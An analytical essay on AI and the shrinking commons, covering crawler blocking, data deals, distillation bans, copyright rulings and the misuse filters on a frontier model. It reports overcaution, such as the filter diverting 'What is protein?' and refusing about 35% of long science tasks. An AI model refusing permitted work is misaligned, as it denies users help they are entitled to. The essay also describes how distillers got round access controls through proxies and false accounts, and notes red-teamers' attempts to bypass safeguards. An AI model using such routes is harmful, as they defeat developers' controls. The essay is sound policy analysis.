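Withheld weights, subject filters and exclusion by country can't be responsible for most of the shrinkage in open knowledge. If every developer published its weights and let anyone use them for anything, programmers would still find it quicker to ask a model than to post on Stack Overflow. Search engines would still put summaries above their links. Companies would still crawl the web for training data, and more might do so because more organisations could build on a strong model. Publishers would have just as much reason to block the crawlers.

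Excluding countries from AI models probably slows the loss of open knowledge. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Russian and Chinese sites for comparison because people in those countries had trouble getting ChatGPT, and activity held up better there. If restrictions were driving people away from open forums, one would expect activity to have fallen more where access was restricted.

Restrictions matter more for where new knowledge is kept. When a programmer fixes a bug with the help of a model on a developer's servers, the developer may keep a record of the problem and its solution, but neither appears on a public page. Vincent and Pham argue that people may now be putting more effort into solving problems than before, and that future models trained on these records can benefit everyone who uses them. They call this arrangement a "quasi-enclosure". It works rather like a public good while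 developers sell access cheaply, but a developer could raise its prices or cut people off at any time.

Open weights would solve only part of this problem. When a programmer runs a model on her own computer, her questions and its answers stay private unless she publishes them, whereas those on Stack Overflow are public by default. But nobody could take away her copy of the model, which would matter more if Stack Overflow declined. The restrictions do little to cause the decline, but they make it more dangerous because developers can withdraw access to the models people use instead.

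### Exclusive data deals

A developer can close off knowledge more directly by paying its owner to withhold it from others. Macpherson and Tumadóttir say that AI companies sign exclusive licences and sue one another to secure data that used to be more widely available. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* names the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde among newspapers that allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, and attributes the pattern to licensing agreements. This doesn't prove that the agreements were exclusive, since a newspaper can sell the same licence to several companies.

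Old books are a clearer case. Noroozian and colleagues cite research on digitised literature in the public domain, much of which is held by companies that claim an exclusive right to use the scans for AI training. The copyright has expired, so in principle anyone may scan the books again, but a university group can hardly rescan a national library. This is close to the case of the publisher who buys the last copies and locks them in a warehouse. It also weakens one of the developers' better defences, that other people can train on the same text.

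These deals restrict access to data, not the use of models, so a company could sign one and still give its model's weights away. But it would have less reason to, because exclusive data is worth less if rivals can download the model trained on it.

### Proposals to protect open knowledge

*To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value* (Werdmuller, 2026) summarises a set of principles that Public Knowledge and Creative Commons published in October 2026. According to this summary, the two groups treat AI training as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. They would also protect scraping in the public interest and oppose anti-bot laws that take no account of the public. They want to change the economics of the web so that publishers have less reason to close off their content.

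This targets the right harm, because it would help the archives and researchers that blocking accidentally shuts out. Werdmuller objects that the principles include no concrete mechanism, and that publishers will keep blocking until there is one. That seems a more serious problem than Downes's denial that the web ever had a bargain, since a new arrangement could be worth making whether or not one existed before.

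Creative Commons is testing one possible mechanism, CC Signals, for people who want to share their work openly but have some say in how AI developers use it. Tumadóttir (2026), in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift*, concedes that copyright alone can't strike this balance, and asks when norms are enough and when sharing needs enforceable conditions. Experience with robots.txt suggests that norms will restrain few companies beyond those that care about their reputation.

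Wikimedia Enterprise already brings in money. According to *Mining the commons*, the Wikimedia Foundation began to pursue licensing deals only after the strain on its servers had become unsustainable and Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, had publicly urged Google, OpenAI and others to pay. The revenue can cover the cost of serving crawlers, but it can't do much about a shortage of editors. Smaller projects could not expect the same terms, because developers can do without their data.

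In a separate essay on rules for data, Vincent makes a more ambitious proposal, that creators bargain collectively with developers. He argues that developers might welcome this because the same rules would stop rivals from copying their models. He imagines a laboratory about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model distilled from its own. If new rules prevented that loss but required the laboratory to pay $3 billion for data, it would still be $2 billion better off. But writers would then get paid by helping developers enforce limits on what others may do with model outputs, which is one of the things critics call enclosure.

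Vincent and Pham deal more directly with the knowledge that now ends up on developers' servers. They propose making users' data exportable, encouraging people to share it, and providing public computing power so that cheap access doesn't depend on a company's willingness to lose money. These proposals are the most promising answer to the quasi-enclosure they describe, but progress would be slow because records of people's work with AI are full of employers' code and private details that few would want to publish.

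Charging for knowledge risks closing it, because a seller has to be able to turn away people who don't pay. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and publisher coalitions want to restrict crawling and charge AI companies for access. Tech Policy Press' *Abundance vs Scarcity* objects that this would recreate scarcity and mainly reward publishers large enough to bargain. Vincent admits that stricter rules will probably put more knowledge under market control. He wants communities to remain free to publish openly, and suggests officially designating some kinds of material as a commons by default.

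Wikimedia Enterprise largely avoids the problem as long as everyone else can still use Wikipedia for free. A site that charges every crawler could avoid it by exempting those run by archives, researchers and journalists. But the site would have to identify those crawlers, and a reporter may not want to reveal herself to the organisation she is investigating.

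## Whether developers may forbid others to train on model outputs

Unlike withholding a model's weights, forbidding customers to train other models on its answers controls what they do with text they have already paid for. Developers want this control because training on a model's answers, called distillation, can transfer some of its abilities to a rival's model even if the rival never sees the weights. Critics call the ban hypocritical because developers trained their own models on other people's text, mostly without asking.

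### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on examples produced by another (the teacher). Suppose a company wants a small, cheap model that answers questions about train times. It starts with an open-weight model that writes good English but often makes arithmetic mistakes.

1. The company writes several thousand questions, such as "A train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?"
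2. It sends them to the teacher. The teacher replies that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and that the train arrives 35 minutes later, at 16:15.
3. The company checks the answers and discards the wrong ones.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, as it would with any other text.
5. It tests the student on new questions.

If the training works, the student can calculate that a train leaving at 22:35 and taking 80 minutes arrives at 23:55, even though that question wasn't among the examples. Including the teacher's working in the examples helps a great deal, because the answer "16:15" alone shows little about how to calculate it. This is one plausible reason why OpenAI forbids users to probe its models' hidden reasoning.

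A company that holds the teacher model's weights can train a student model on more than the teacher's text. At each point in the text, the teacher gives every possible next word a probability, perhaps 90% for one and 6% for another, and the student can learn to match all these probabilities. API customers usually see only the text.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes an early case in which Stanford researchers combined Meta's open-weight model Llama with answers from ChatGPT to make Alpaca, a much smaller model that produced similar output. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a later case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another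 OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and developers who use it still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

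### The accusations against six Chinese companies

A company that distils another developer's model through an account in its own name, paying the listed price, may be breaking its contract, but the developer knows who the customer is and can close the account. If the company instead collects answers through thousands of false accounts, the developer can no longer choose its customers.

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The three US security agencies say the companies sent requests through resellers that hid who was asking, and through grey-market proxies called "transfer stations" that evaded geographic limits.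 The companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and used software that switched to another route when a model's developer blocked one. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July, at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that they called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This defence doesn't answer the agencies' later charge, because the agencies also call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". They object to the use of proxies, the breach of terms and the scale of the collection.

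Sources disagree more about how much distillation has helped China. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side's account suits its interests.

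The number of tokens a company extracts from another developer's model doesn't show how much distillation helped it. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so a company that extracted a few billion must have found most of its training text elsewhere. But a small number of worked solutions can matter more than a great deal of ordinary web text, and a billion tokens of answers would cost only $50,000 at Fable 5's launch price. Distillation also works best for a company that already has a good student model to train, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of other factors.

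American companies borrow from Chinese ones too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. These developers don't need false accounts to do so, because the Chinese companies chose to release the models.

### The argument from consistency

Critics of the ban on training with outputs often start with how developers got their own training data. A blogger, mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, complains that Anthropic built its models from the open internet and then treated anyone who did the same with its outputs as a thief. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, call the result an "uncomfortable asymmetry". In full, the argument runs:

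1. Developers hold that learning from published work needs no permission from its authors.
2. A model's answers are also material that others can learn from.
3. There is no relevant difference between the two.
4. Therefore developers can't object when others train on their models' answers.

The second premise is truer of some answers than others. A developer sends an answer privately to one customer, so it isn't published the way a newspaper article is. But once the customer posts it online, anyone can read it, and large public collections of such answers now exist.

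Even if all the premises are true, developers need only treat both cases alike to be consistent. A developer could do this by lifting its ban or by asking authors for permission. A novelist who thinks companies should have asked before training on her books can fairly accuse them of hypocrisy, but she can't use this argument to defend distillation unless she gives up her own complaint. The argument is more awkward for developers, because they rely on its first premise in court.

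### US rulings on training and fair use

American judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. They have not settled on one rule for AI. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026) summarises the main cases. Shimel runs a publishing company and opposes training AI on copyrighted work without payment, but his account of the rulings is careful.

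| Case | Decision on training | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Fair use where Anthropic had acquired the books lawfully | Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion; final approval came in July 2026 |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Meta won because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to their market | A trial court's ruling on one set of evidence; the Justice Department cited it in September 2026 |
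| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | Not fair use, because Ross was building a competing product | An appeals court upheld the decision on 29 September 2026 |
| The New York Times and others v. OpenAI | None yet on the central question | Still before a trial judge in New York |

In Bartz, Judge William Alsup compared training to a reader learning from books. He considered Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from pirate libraries separately, and found that a later plan to train on them did not excuse it. In Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria warned that models that can produce large amounts of competing text could damage authors' markets, and said that better evidence might have changed the result.

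Ross built an AI search tool for lawyers using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the appeals court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and Ross used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

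Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, treats the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* as a warning to chatbot developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't cover wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A chatbot that drafts emails competes less directly with any one author than Ross's tool did with Westlaw, so the ruling threatens developers most where their products do the same job as the text they trained on.

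Four weeks before that ruling, on 1 September, the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in the New York case by filing a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of a lawsuit it isn't part of. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026), a copyright scholar who agrees with most of the statement, explains that the judge is free to ignore it. The department argued that training is highly transformative because the developer copies text to extract statistical patterns of vocabulary, syntax and knowledge rather than to republish it. It said the court should treat a model's later reproduction of a protected passage as a separate issue. It also rejected Chhabria's theory of market harm.

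The Justice Department argued partly on economic grounds, warning that compulsory "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the statement surprised key agencies, so it may not represent a settled view across the government.

American law therefore gives the first premise of the consistency argument good but incomplete support. That support is strongest for work that a developer obtained lawfully and doesn't compete with directly. The department's reasoning would also cover distillation, because a student model extracts statistical patterns from the teacher model's answers just as the teacher extracted them from books.

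### Five possible differences

Developers can still reject the argument's third premise by pointing to something that separates a distiller from a company that trains on public text.

Customers accept a contract when they open an account, and those who promise not to train on a model's outputs break that promise if they do. Most authors, by contrast, had no contract with the companies that crawled their pages. But many websites post terms that forbid scraping, and Henderson and Lemley note that developers may not have followed them.

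American courts generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, and are much less willing to enforce terms that are only posted on a site. In Meta v. Bright Data, a judge held that a company had not breached Facebook's and Instagram's terms by collecting public posts without logging in. A developer can therefore argue, without contradicting itself, that its customers agreed to its terms but its crawler never agreed to the terms of the sites it visited. But a rule based on clicking "accept" rewards whoever puts up a login page. An author who wants the same protection has to stop strangers from reading her work freely, so the rule would encourage the defensive enclosure already closing parts of the web.

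The contract also doesn't justify letting developers demand the promise. A customer who dislikes it will find similar conditions at most large American AI companies.

Opening false accounts is wrong whatever the customer does with the model's answers. In Bartz, Alsup separated how Anthropic got its books from what it did with them. The same reasoning suggests that a company that lies to obtain a model's answers should be held responsible for the lie, a wrong that a company buying them honestly has not committed. Some distillers lie because developers refuse to serve them, but that does not excuse the lie. Authors have the same complaint against any developer that downloaded pirated copies or disguised its crawlers.

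A chatbot distilled from another company's model can substitute for that model and take customers from the company, while few people will decide against buying a novel because a model has trained on it. Models can substitute for some other kinds of writing, though. A reader who gets a summary of the news from a model may not open the newspaper.

Developers are in a weak position to rely on this difference. OpenAI benefits from the Justice Department's argument that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition as such, only from copies or close imitations of what they wrote. If that is right, training a rival chatbot on a developer's outputs doesn't wrong the developer merely because the two products compete, as long as the rival composes its own answers. If competition does count, as it did in Ross, newspapers can also object to competition from chatbots trained on their articles. Honest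 distillers have also paid for the answers they use, whereas developers paid most authors nothing.

Anthropic objects that a model trained on Claude's answers will lack Claude's safeguards. Few authors could make a similar objection, although a medical writer might if a model repeated her advice on doses without the warnings. This is the best reason to treat model outputs differently from ordinary writing, because it concerns the safety of people who never signed the contract. But it applies only when the new model could learn something dangerous, and not, for example, when it learns to read train timetables.

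Distillation could weaken US limits on selling advanced chips to China, because Chinese developers could get some of the benefit of American computing power by training on the outputs of American models. This national security risk is a reason to control who buys access, but not to stop a university in Ohio from training a small model on answers it paid for.

The Justice Department cited the same concern, national security, as a reason to let developers train on authors' work without paying. Shimel compares bills that were before Congress in September. One would let copyright owners subpoena a developer to find out whether it used their work, and another would make developers file notices about copyrighted training material. A third, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government help model owners identify and deter unauthorised extraction. "Intellectual property becomes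 strategically important after it enters the model," he writes. A government that cares only about national advantage can consistently support both unpaid training on authors' work and protection for models, but then it is no longer claiming to treat authors and developers fairly.

An honest American customer who wants to train a harmless model deceives nobody, removes no important safeguard and doesn't help China. The developer can still object that she would break her contract and might compete with it, but many authors can make a version of both complaints about the developer.

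### Whether courts would enforce the ban

Henderson and Lemley think a developer that relied on the contract in court would struggle to win. When they published their article in 2025, developers had suspended accounts, but as far as they knew, none had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of these terms.

The developer usually gives up any rights in outputs, so it has little to own. Under its consumer terms, as Henderson and Lemley quote them, Anthropic assigns those rights to the user only if the user complies with the rest of the contract. If a user breaks the contract, Anthropic might therefore keep any rights that exist.

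Developers probably don't own copyright in their models' outputs. The US Copyright Office registers only works created by humans. Its 2023 guidance gives the example of a user who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The model determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure, so nobody owns copyright in the poem. A creative enough prompt or heavy editing may give rise to some rights, but they would belong to the user. Without copyright in the outputs, a developer suing over a rival chatbot would get no help from the ruling in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, because Thomson Reuters owned the headnotes in that case.

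If a developer has no copyright in its model's outputs, it has to sue for breach of contract, and copyright law may block that claim too. Congress deliberately left some things free for everyone to copy, including facts and ideas. If a company could forbid copying them through standard terms that millions of people accept, it would recreate the right that Congress withheld. The Copyright Act therefore preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract law is state law, and federal appeals courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent to a copyright claim.

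In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database, on the grounds that a simple contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright. Many other courts have followed it. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, took a different view in 2022, when it rejected a claim by the website Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions of song lyrics in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that it was trying to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Henderson and Lemley think a developer suing over distillation would be in almost exactly the same position as Genius.

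Alsup went further in a 2024 case in which the social network X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. X owned no copyright in its users' posts, and Alsup found that it was trying to "yank into its private domain and hold for sale information open to all". That description is close to a definition of enclosure, and it fits model outputs that people have posted online better than outputs that only one customer has seen. Alsup also said he was not dealing with a contract that two sophisticated parties had negotiated, so a developer might still be able to enforce a ban that it negotiated individually with large customers.

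Henderson and Lemley conclude that clauses forbidding competition are the least likely of all AI terms to survive a legal challenge, partly because they also raise problems under competition law. They accept that their case isn't certain. When they wrote, no court had decided whether machine-written text falls within the subject matter of copyright. They think it does, because facts have no human author either, and preemption still covers facts in a literary work. If a court disagreed, the Copyright Act might not displace the contract, and the lack of copyright would help the developer. In the Seventh Circuit, the developer might win even if the court agreed with them on this point.

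Even an enforceable contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT a thousand questions and posts the answers, and a start-up that has never had an OpenAI account trains a model on them. The start-up promised OpenAI nothing, so it has broken no contract. OpenAI might sue the student, but it generally lets users share outputs, and a student could hardly pay for the loss of a large customer contract.

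Other laws don't fill the gap:

- Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it.
- Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the main federal law against hacking hasn't covered people who only misuse a service they are allowed to enter.
- The law against breaking digital locks protects copyrighted works, and outputs mostly aren't copyrighted.

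Developers would have a stronger legal case against someone who had bypassed a login. The law therefore treats false accounts more severely than honest distillation, as the argument about deception suggests it should. But the law may not help much against a company in China, and closing accounts remains the developer's main remedy.

Developers also have a reason not to sue. If a court held that terms of service can forbid training, publishers could enforce the "do not train" clauses they are adding to their own sites, and developers need those sites more than they need to punish a distiller. A ban that no court has tested can still deter people. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers whose results they disliked by claiming the research broke their terms. The ban restrains the people who do the least harm, because a careful university lawyer will probably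 advise against training on outputs, while a company that already uses false accounts won't be deterred.

### The European opt-out

European Union law gives authors a more definite rule than American fair use does. The 2019 copyright directive generally allows companies to mine published work for data unless the owner opts out, and Henderson and Lemley point out that websites must do so by machine-readable means. Unlike the authors who sued in Kadrey, a newspaper that opts out this way doesn't need to prove market harm.

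Learning from published work in Europe therefore needs permission only if the owner has objected. A developer that respected every opt-out could reasonably ask others to respect its own, since it would be claiming nothing that it denied to authors. But the opt-out reserves rights that come from copyright, so a developer with no copyright in its model's answers would still have to rely on its contract.

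### Model providers as common carriers

The blogger vrypan proposes treating AI companies like telephone companies, which were common carriers and so had to serve the public on neutral terms. Telephone companies could charge for calls and earn back the cost of their networks, but they couldn't decide who made lawful calls or what services customers built on top. A developer could likewise charge as much as customers would pay for answers, but customers could use those answers for any lawful purpose, including distillation. vrypan thinks this would compensate society better than royalties, because people would keep the right to build on models made from their knowledge.

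The proposal fits the reciprocity argument well. Developers would leave their outputs open to learning, as authors' work was open to them, and nobody would have to calculate how much of a model's value came from public text. Legislatures, not companies, would decide which uses are too dangerous, as Henderson and Lemley prefer, although laws may lag behind new abilities.

An important difference between a model and a telephone network is that distillation copies some of what the developer sells, whereas using the network to start a rival business doesn't copy any part of the network. vrypan accepts that prices would probably rise in the short term if developers couldn't forbid distillation, because selling answers below cost would subsidise future competitors.

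The price increase could be large. Suppose a developer sells a billion tokens of answers for $50,000, and the buyer uses them to train a rival model that costs the developer $2 million in profit. To recover that loss from the buyer alone, the developer would have to charge 41 times as much. It could instead raise prices for everyone, but then a student who only wants help with an essay would help cover the loss. Or it could charge more for answers used in training, but then it would have to find out what its customers did with them, and vrypan wants to end that kind of control.

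Under a milder reform, courts would not enforce bans on training with honestly bought answers, but developers would remain free to choose their customers. This would protect the start-up that trains on posted answers and reassure the university's lawyer. But a developer could still close the account of anyone it caught distilling. To prevent that, the law would have to make developers serve customers they would rather refuse, as telephone companies had to. A general duty to serve would conflict with trusted access programmes and with developers' own exclusions by country, so it would need exceptions for safety and security. Developers would then have a strong incentive to describe commercial refusals as safety or security measures.

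## The safety case for restrictions and its cost to learning and research

Developers decide which uses are too dangerous when they filter subjects, vet users or keep a model from the public. Their main justification is that some people would use the model to cause serious harm. That risk, if real, would justify a restriction even if the developer had no competitors.

### The misuse argument

Applied to a filter on biology or cybersecurity, the argument runs as follows:

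1. Without the filter, the model would give some people a dangerous ability that they couldn't get from public sources.
2. The filter substantially reduces that danger.
3. The reduction is worth more than what legitimate users lose.
4. No narrower measure would reduce the danger nearly as much.
5. The developer is fit to judge these matters.
6. Therefore the developer is justified in imposing the filter.

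When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic defined the danger as "uplift", meaning information or advice that helps someone cause serious harm and that they couldn't get elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. A model that answers alarming questions provides uplift only if people using it can do more than people with only the internet.

If the first four premises are true but the developer is a poor judge, the filter may still be good, but someone else should set it.

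### Evidence on biology and chemistry

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues made this comparison with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers, while the rest had only the internet.

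Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but chance could explain that gap. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial was too small to settle the question, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

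The models in that trial were about a year old when Fable 5 came out. In the newer model's system card, Anthropic reports tests, mostly with trained scientists, that assessed written plans rather than laboratory work. In one, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that the model gave significant uplift, though three people make a very small comparison group. In another, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

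Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI expert for 16 hours on a plan to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were generalists, and two of their teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. These results suggest that the model can replace some scarce expertise that a weapons programme might lack. But every team used the model, so the time saved is only an estimate. With three teams in each group, one or two unusually good biologists could also explain the generalists' better results.

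Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It described the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model". The model invented citations, made over-optimistic plans and recovered poorly from its mistakes, and people with more expertise benefited more from using it.

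These findings are compatible with the novice trial. A beginner in a laboratory lacks practical skill, which a chatbot teaches badly, while a trained biologist may mainly lack expertise from another specialty. The evidence of uplift is therefore weak for amateurs and moderate for trained teams. That makes filtering harder, because trained biologists also have the most legitimate uses for the model.

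### Evidence on hacking

The evidence that models have dangerous abilities is much stronger in cybersecurity, where a model can carry out the work itself. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

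By December the institute had built a much harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

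The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. This is the right way to judge whether the models are dangerous without restrictions, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do. The network was also probably easier to attack than a real one, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start.

An outside evaluator, Irregular, also found a sharp rise in ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in tests on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

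Someone with $50 and a search engine could not have done what GPT-6.2 Astra did, so the first premise is well supported for hacking. The advantage may not last, since the AI Security Institute has found that open-weight models are only months behind the frontier at hacking. Even a few months would help if defenders used them to fix their software.

### How much the filters prevent

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 made no progress in the company's tests of offensive hacking when the model's filters were on and set to block requests outright. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and didn't find one, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing every bypass is probably impossible. It aims to make bypasses slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone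 uses them widely.

The filters are less effective against some of the actors that worry Anthropic most. As evidence that people would misuse the model, the company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. But it says in the June card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model, for instance by stealing the weights.

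Filters on one company's model also prevent less misuse if a person can get the same help from another company. The misuse argument is therefore strongest for the leading model in a field and weakens as other models catch up, unless their developers impose similar filters.

### Textbook knowledge and skilled help

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release, the filter sent the question to a less capable model, but that Fable 5 soon answered the same question normally.

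Any school biology textbook explains what protein is, so by Anthropic's own definition a direct answer from Fable 5 would not have given anyone uplift, and the filter protected no one. The writer lost very little, because Opus 4.8 can explain protein too. Even if Anthropic had refused to answer at all, the knowledge would still have been available in textbooks.

A textbook can't replace skilled help with a particular experiment. A chemist whose reaction keeps failing may need someone to look at her results, work out which of a dozen possible causes is the likely one, and suggest what to change. If a filter blocks this kind of help, it withholds something valuable both from her and from anyone trying to make a weapon.

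Critics sometimes object that everything a model knows is already public, which is a good argument against filtering school biology but a weak one against filtering research. The facts someone needs might be scattered across 300 papers, some of which are wrong. A model that finds the papers, rejects the mistakes and applies the rest to a particular problem has done expert work, even though all the information was public. The June card says that the model's help could save even experts in the field substantial time.

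A textbook is a weaker substitute for a model's help when a student doesn't own the book or can't follow it. If the model refuses to explain a chapter to her, she loses a tutor, perhaps the only one she could afford. The refusal makes it harder for her to learn, though it removes nothing from the commons.

### False alarms

When misuse is rare, a filter designed to catch it mostly flags legitimate use. Suppose a model's filters flag 5% of 1,000,000 sessions, or 50,000, including all 100 that are malicious. Legitimate users then account for the other 49,900, or 99.8% of the flagged sessions.

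The 5% is based on Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5%, so it is slightly too high. The million sessions and the 100 malicious ones are invented. The calculation also assumes perfect detection, which favours the filters.

The share of false alarms, 99.8%, is high mainly because few people are malicious, so it doesn't show that the filters are unjustified. Similarly, nearly everyone who sets off an airport metal detector is carrying something harmless. In this example there are 499 false alarms for each malicious session. If each false alarm costs the user $5 in lost time and weaker answers, the total is about $250,000, or about $2,500 for each malicious session. The filters are then worthwhile if the malicious sessions they stop would each have caused more than $2,500 of damage on average. One serious cyberattack could cost far more than the whole $250,000.

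But this assumes that a malicious user gives up when the filter catches him. If 90 of the 100 get equally good help elsewhere, the filters have stopped only ten, and stopping each of those has to prevent about $25,000 of damage.

The percentage is also a poor measure of whether a filter has improved. A narrower filter that flagged 7,500 sessions and still caught all 100 malicious ones would cause about 85% fewer false alarms, yet 98.7% of its flags would still fall on legitimate users.

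The rate can be far above average for scientific work. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The model flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. This figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 5%, because long technical tasks give a filter more chances to trigger than ordinary conversations.

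Other safety measures, such as data retention, can also hinder research. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private test questions for 30 days. The public therefore had less independent evidence about the model. Anthropic has since let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention.

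### Whether narrower filters would do

On 7 August, two months after the launch, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the rules the filter learns from, describing harmless uses in detail, and then retrained it. In tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The filter now lets through most questions about health and most classroom biology, but it still diverts virology, toxicology, molecular design and professional drug development.

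A narrower filter was clearly possible, but Anthropic didn't have one in June. The company says waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The broad filter let most other people use Fable 5 in the meantime. This is a reasonable defence of a broad filter as a temporary measure, but it gets weaker the longer the filter stays broad.

Some false alarms will remain, because dangerous research and useful research can look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic therefore leaves a safety margin by deliberately blocking some requests that are very likely harmless.

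In September Anthropic also narrowed the cybersecurity filter. The filter lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software but not write code to exploit them. Programmers using Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The filter still diverts penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card that these safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

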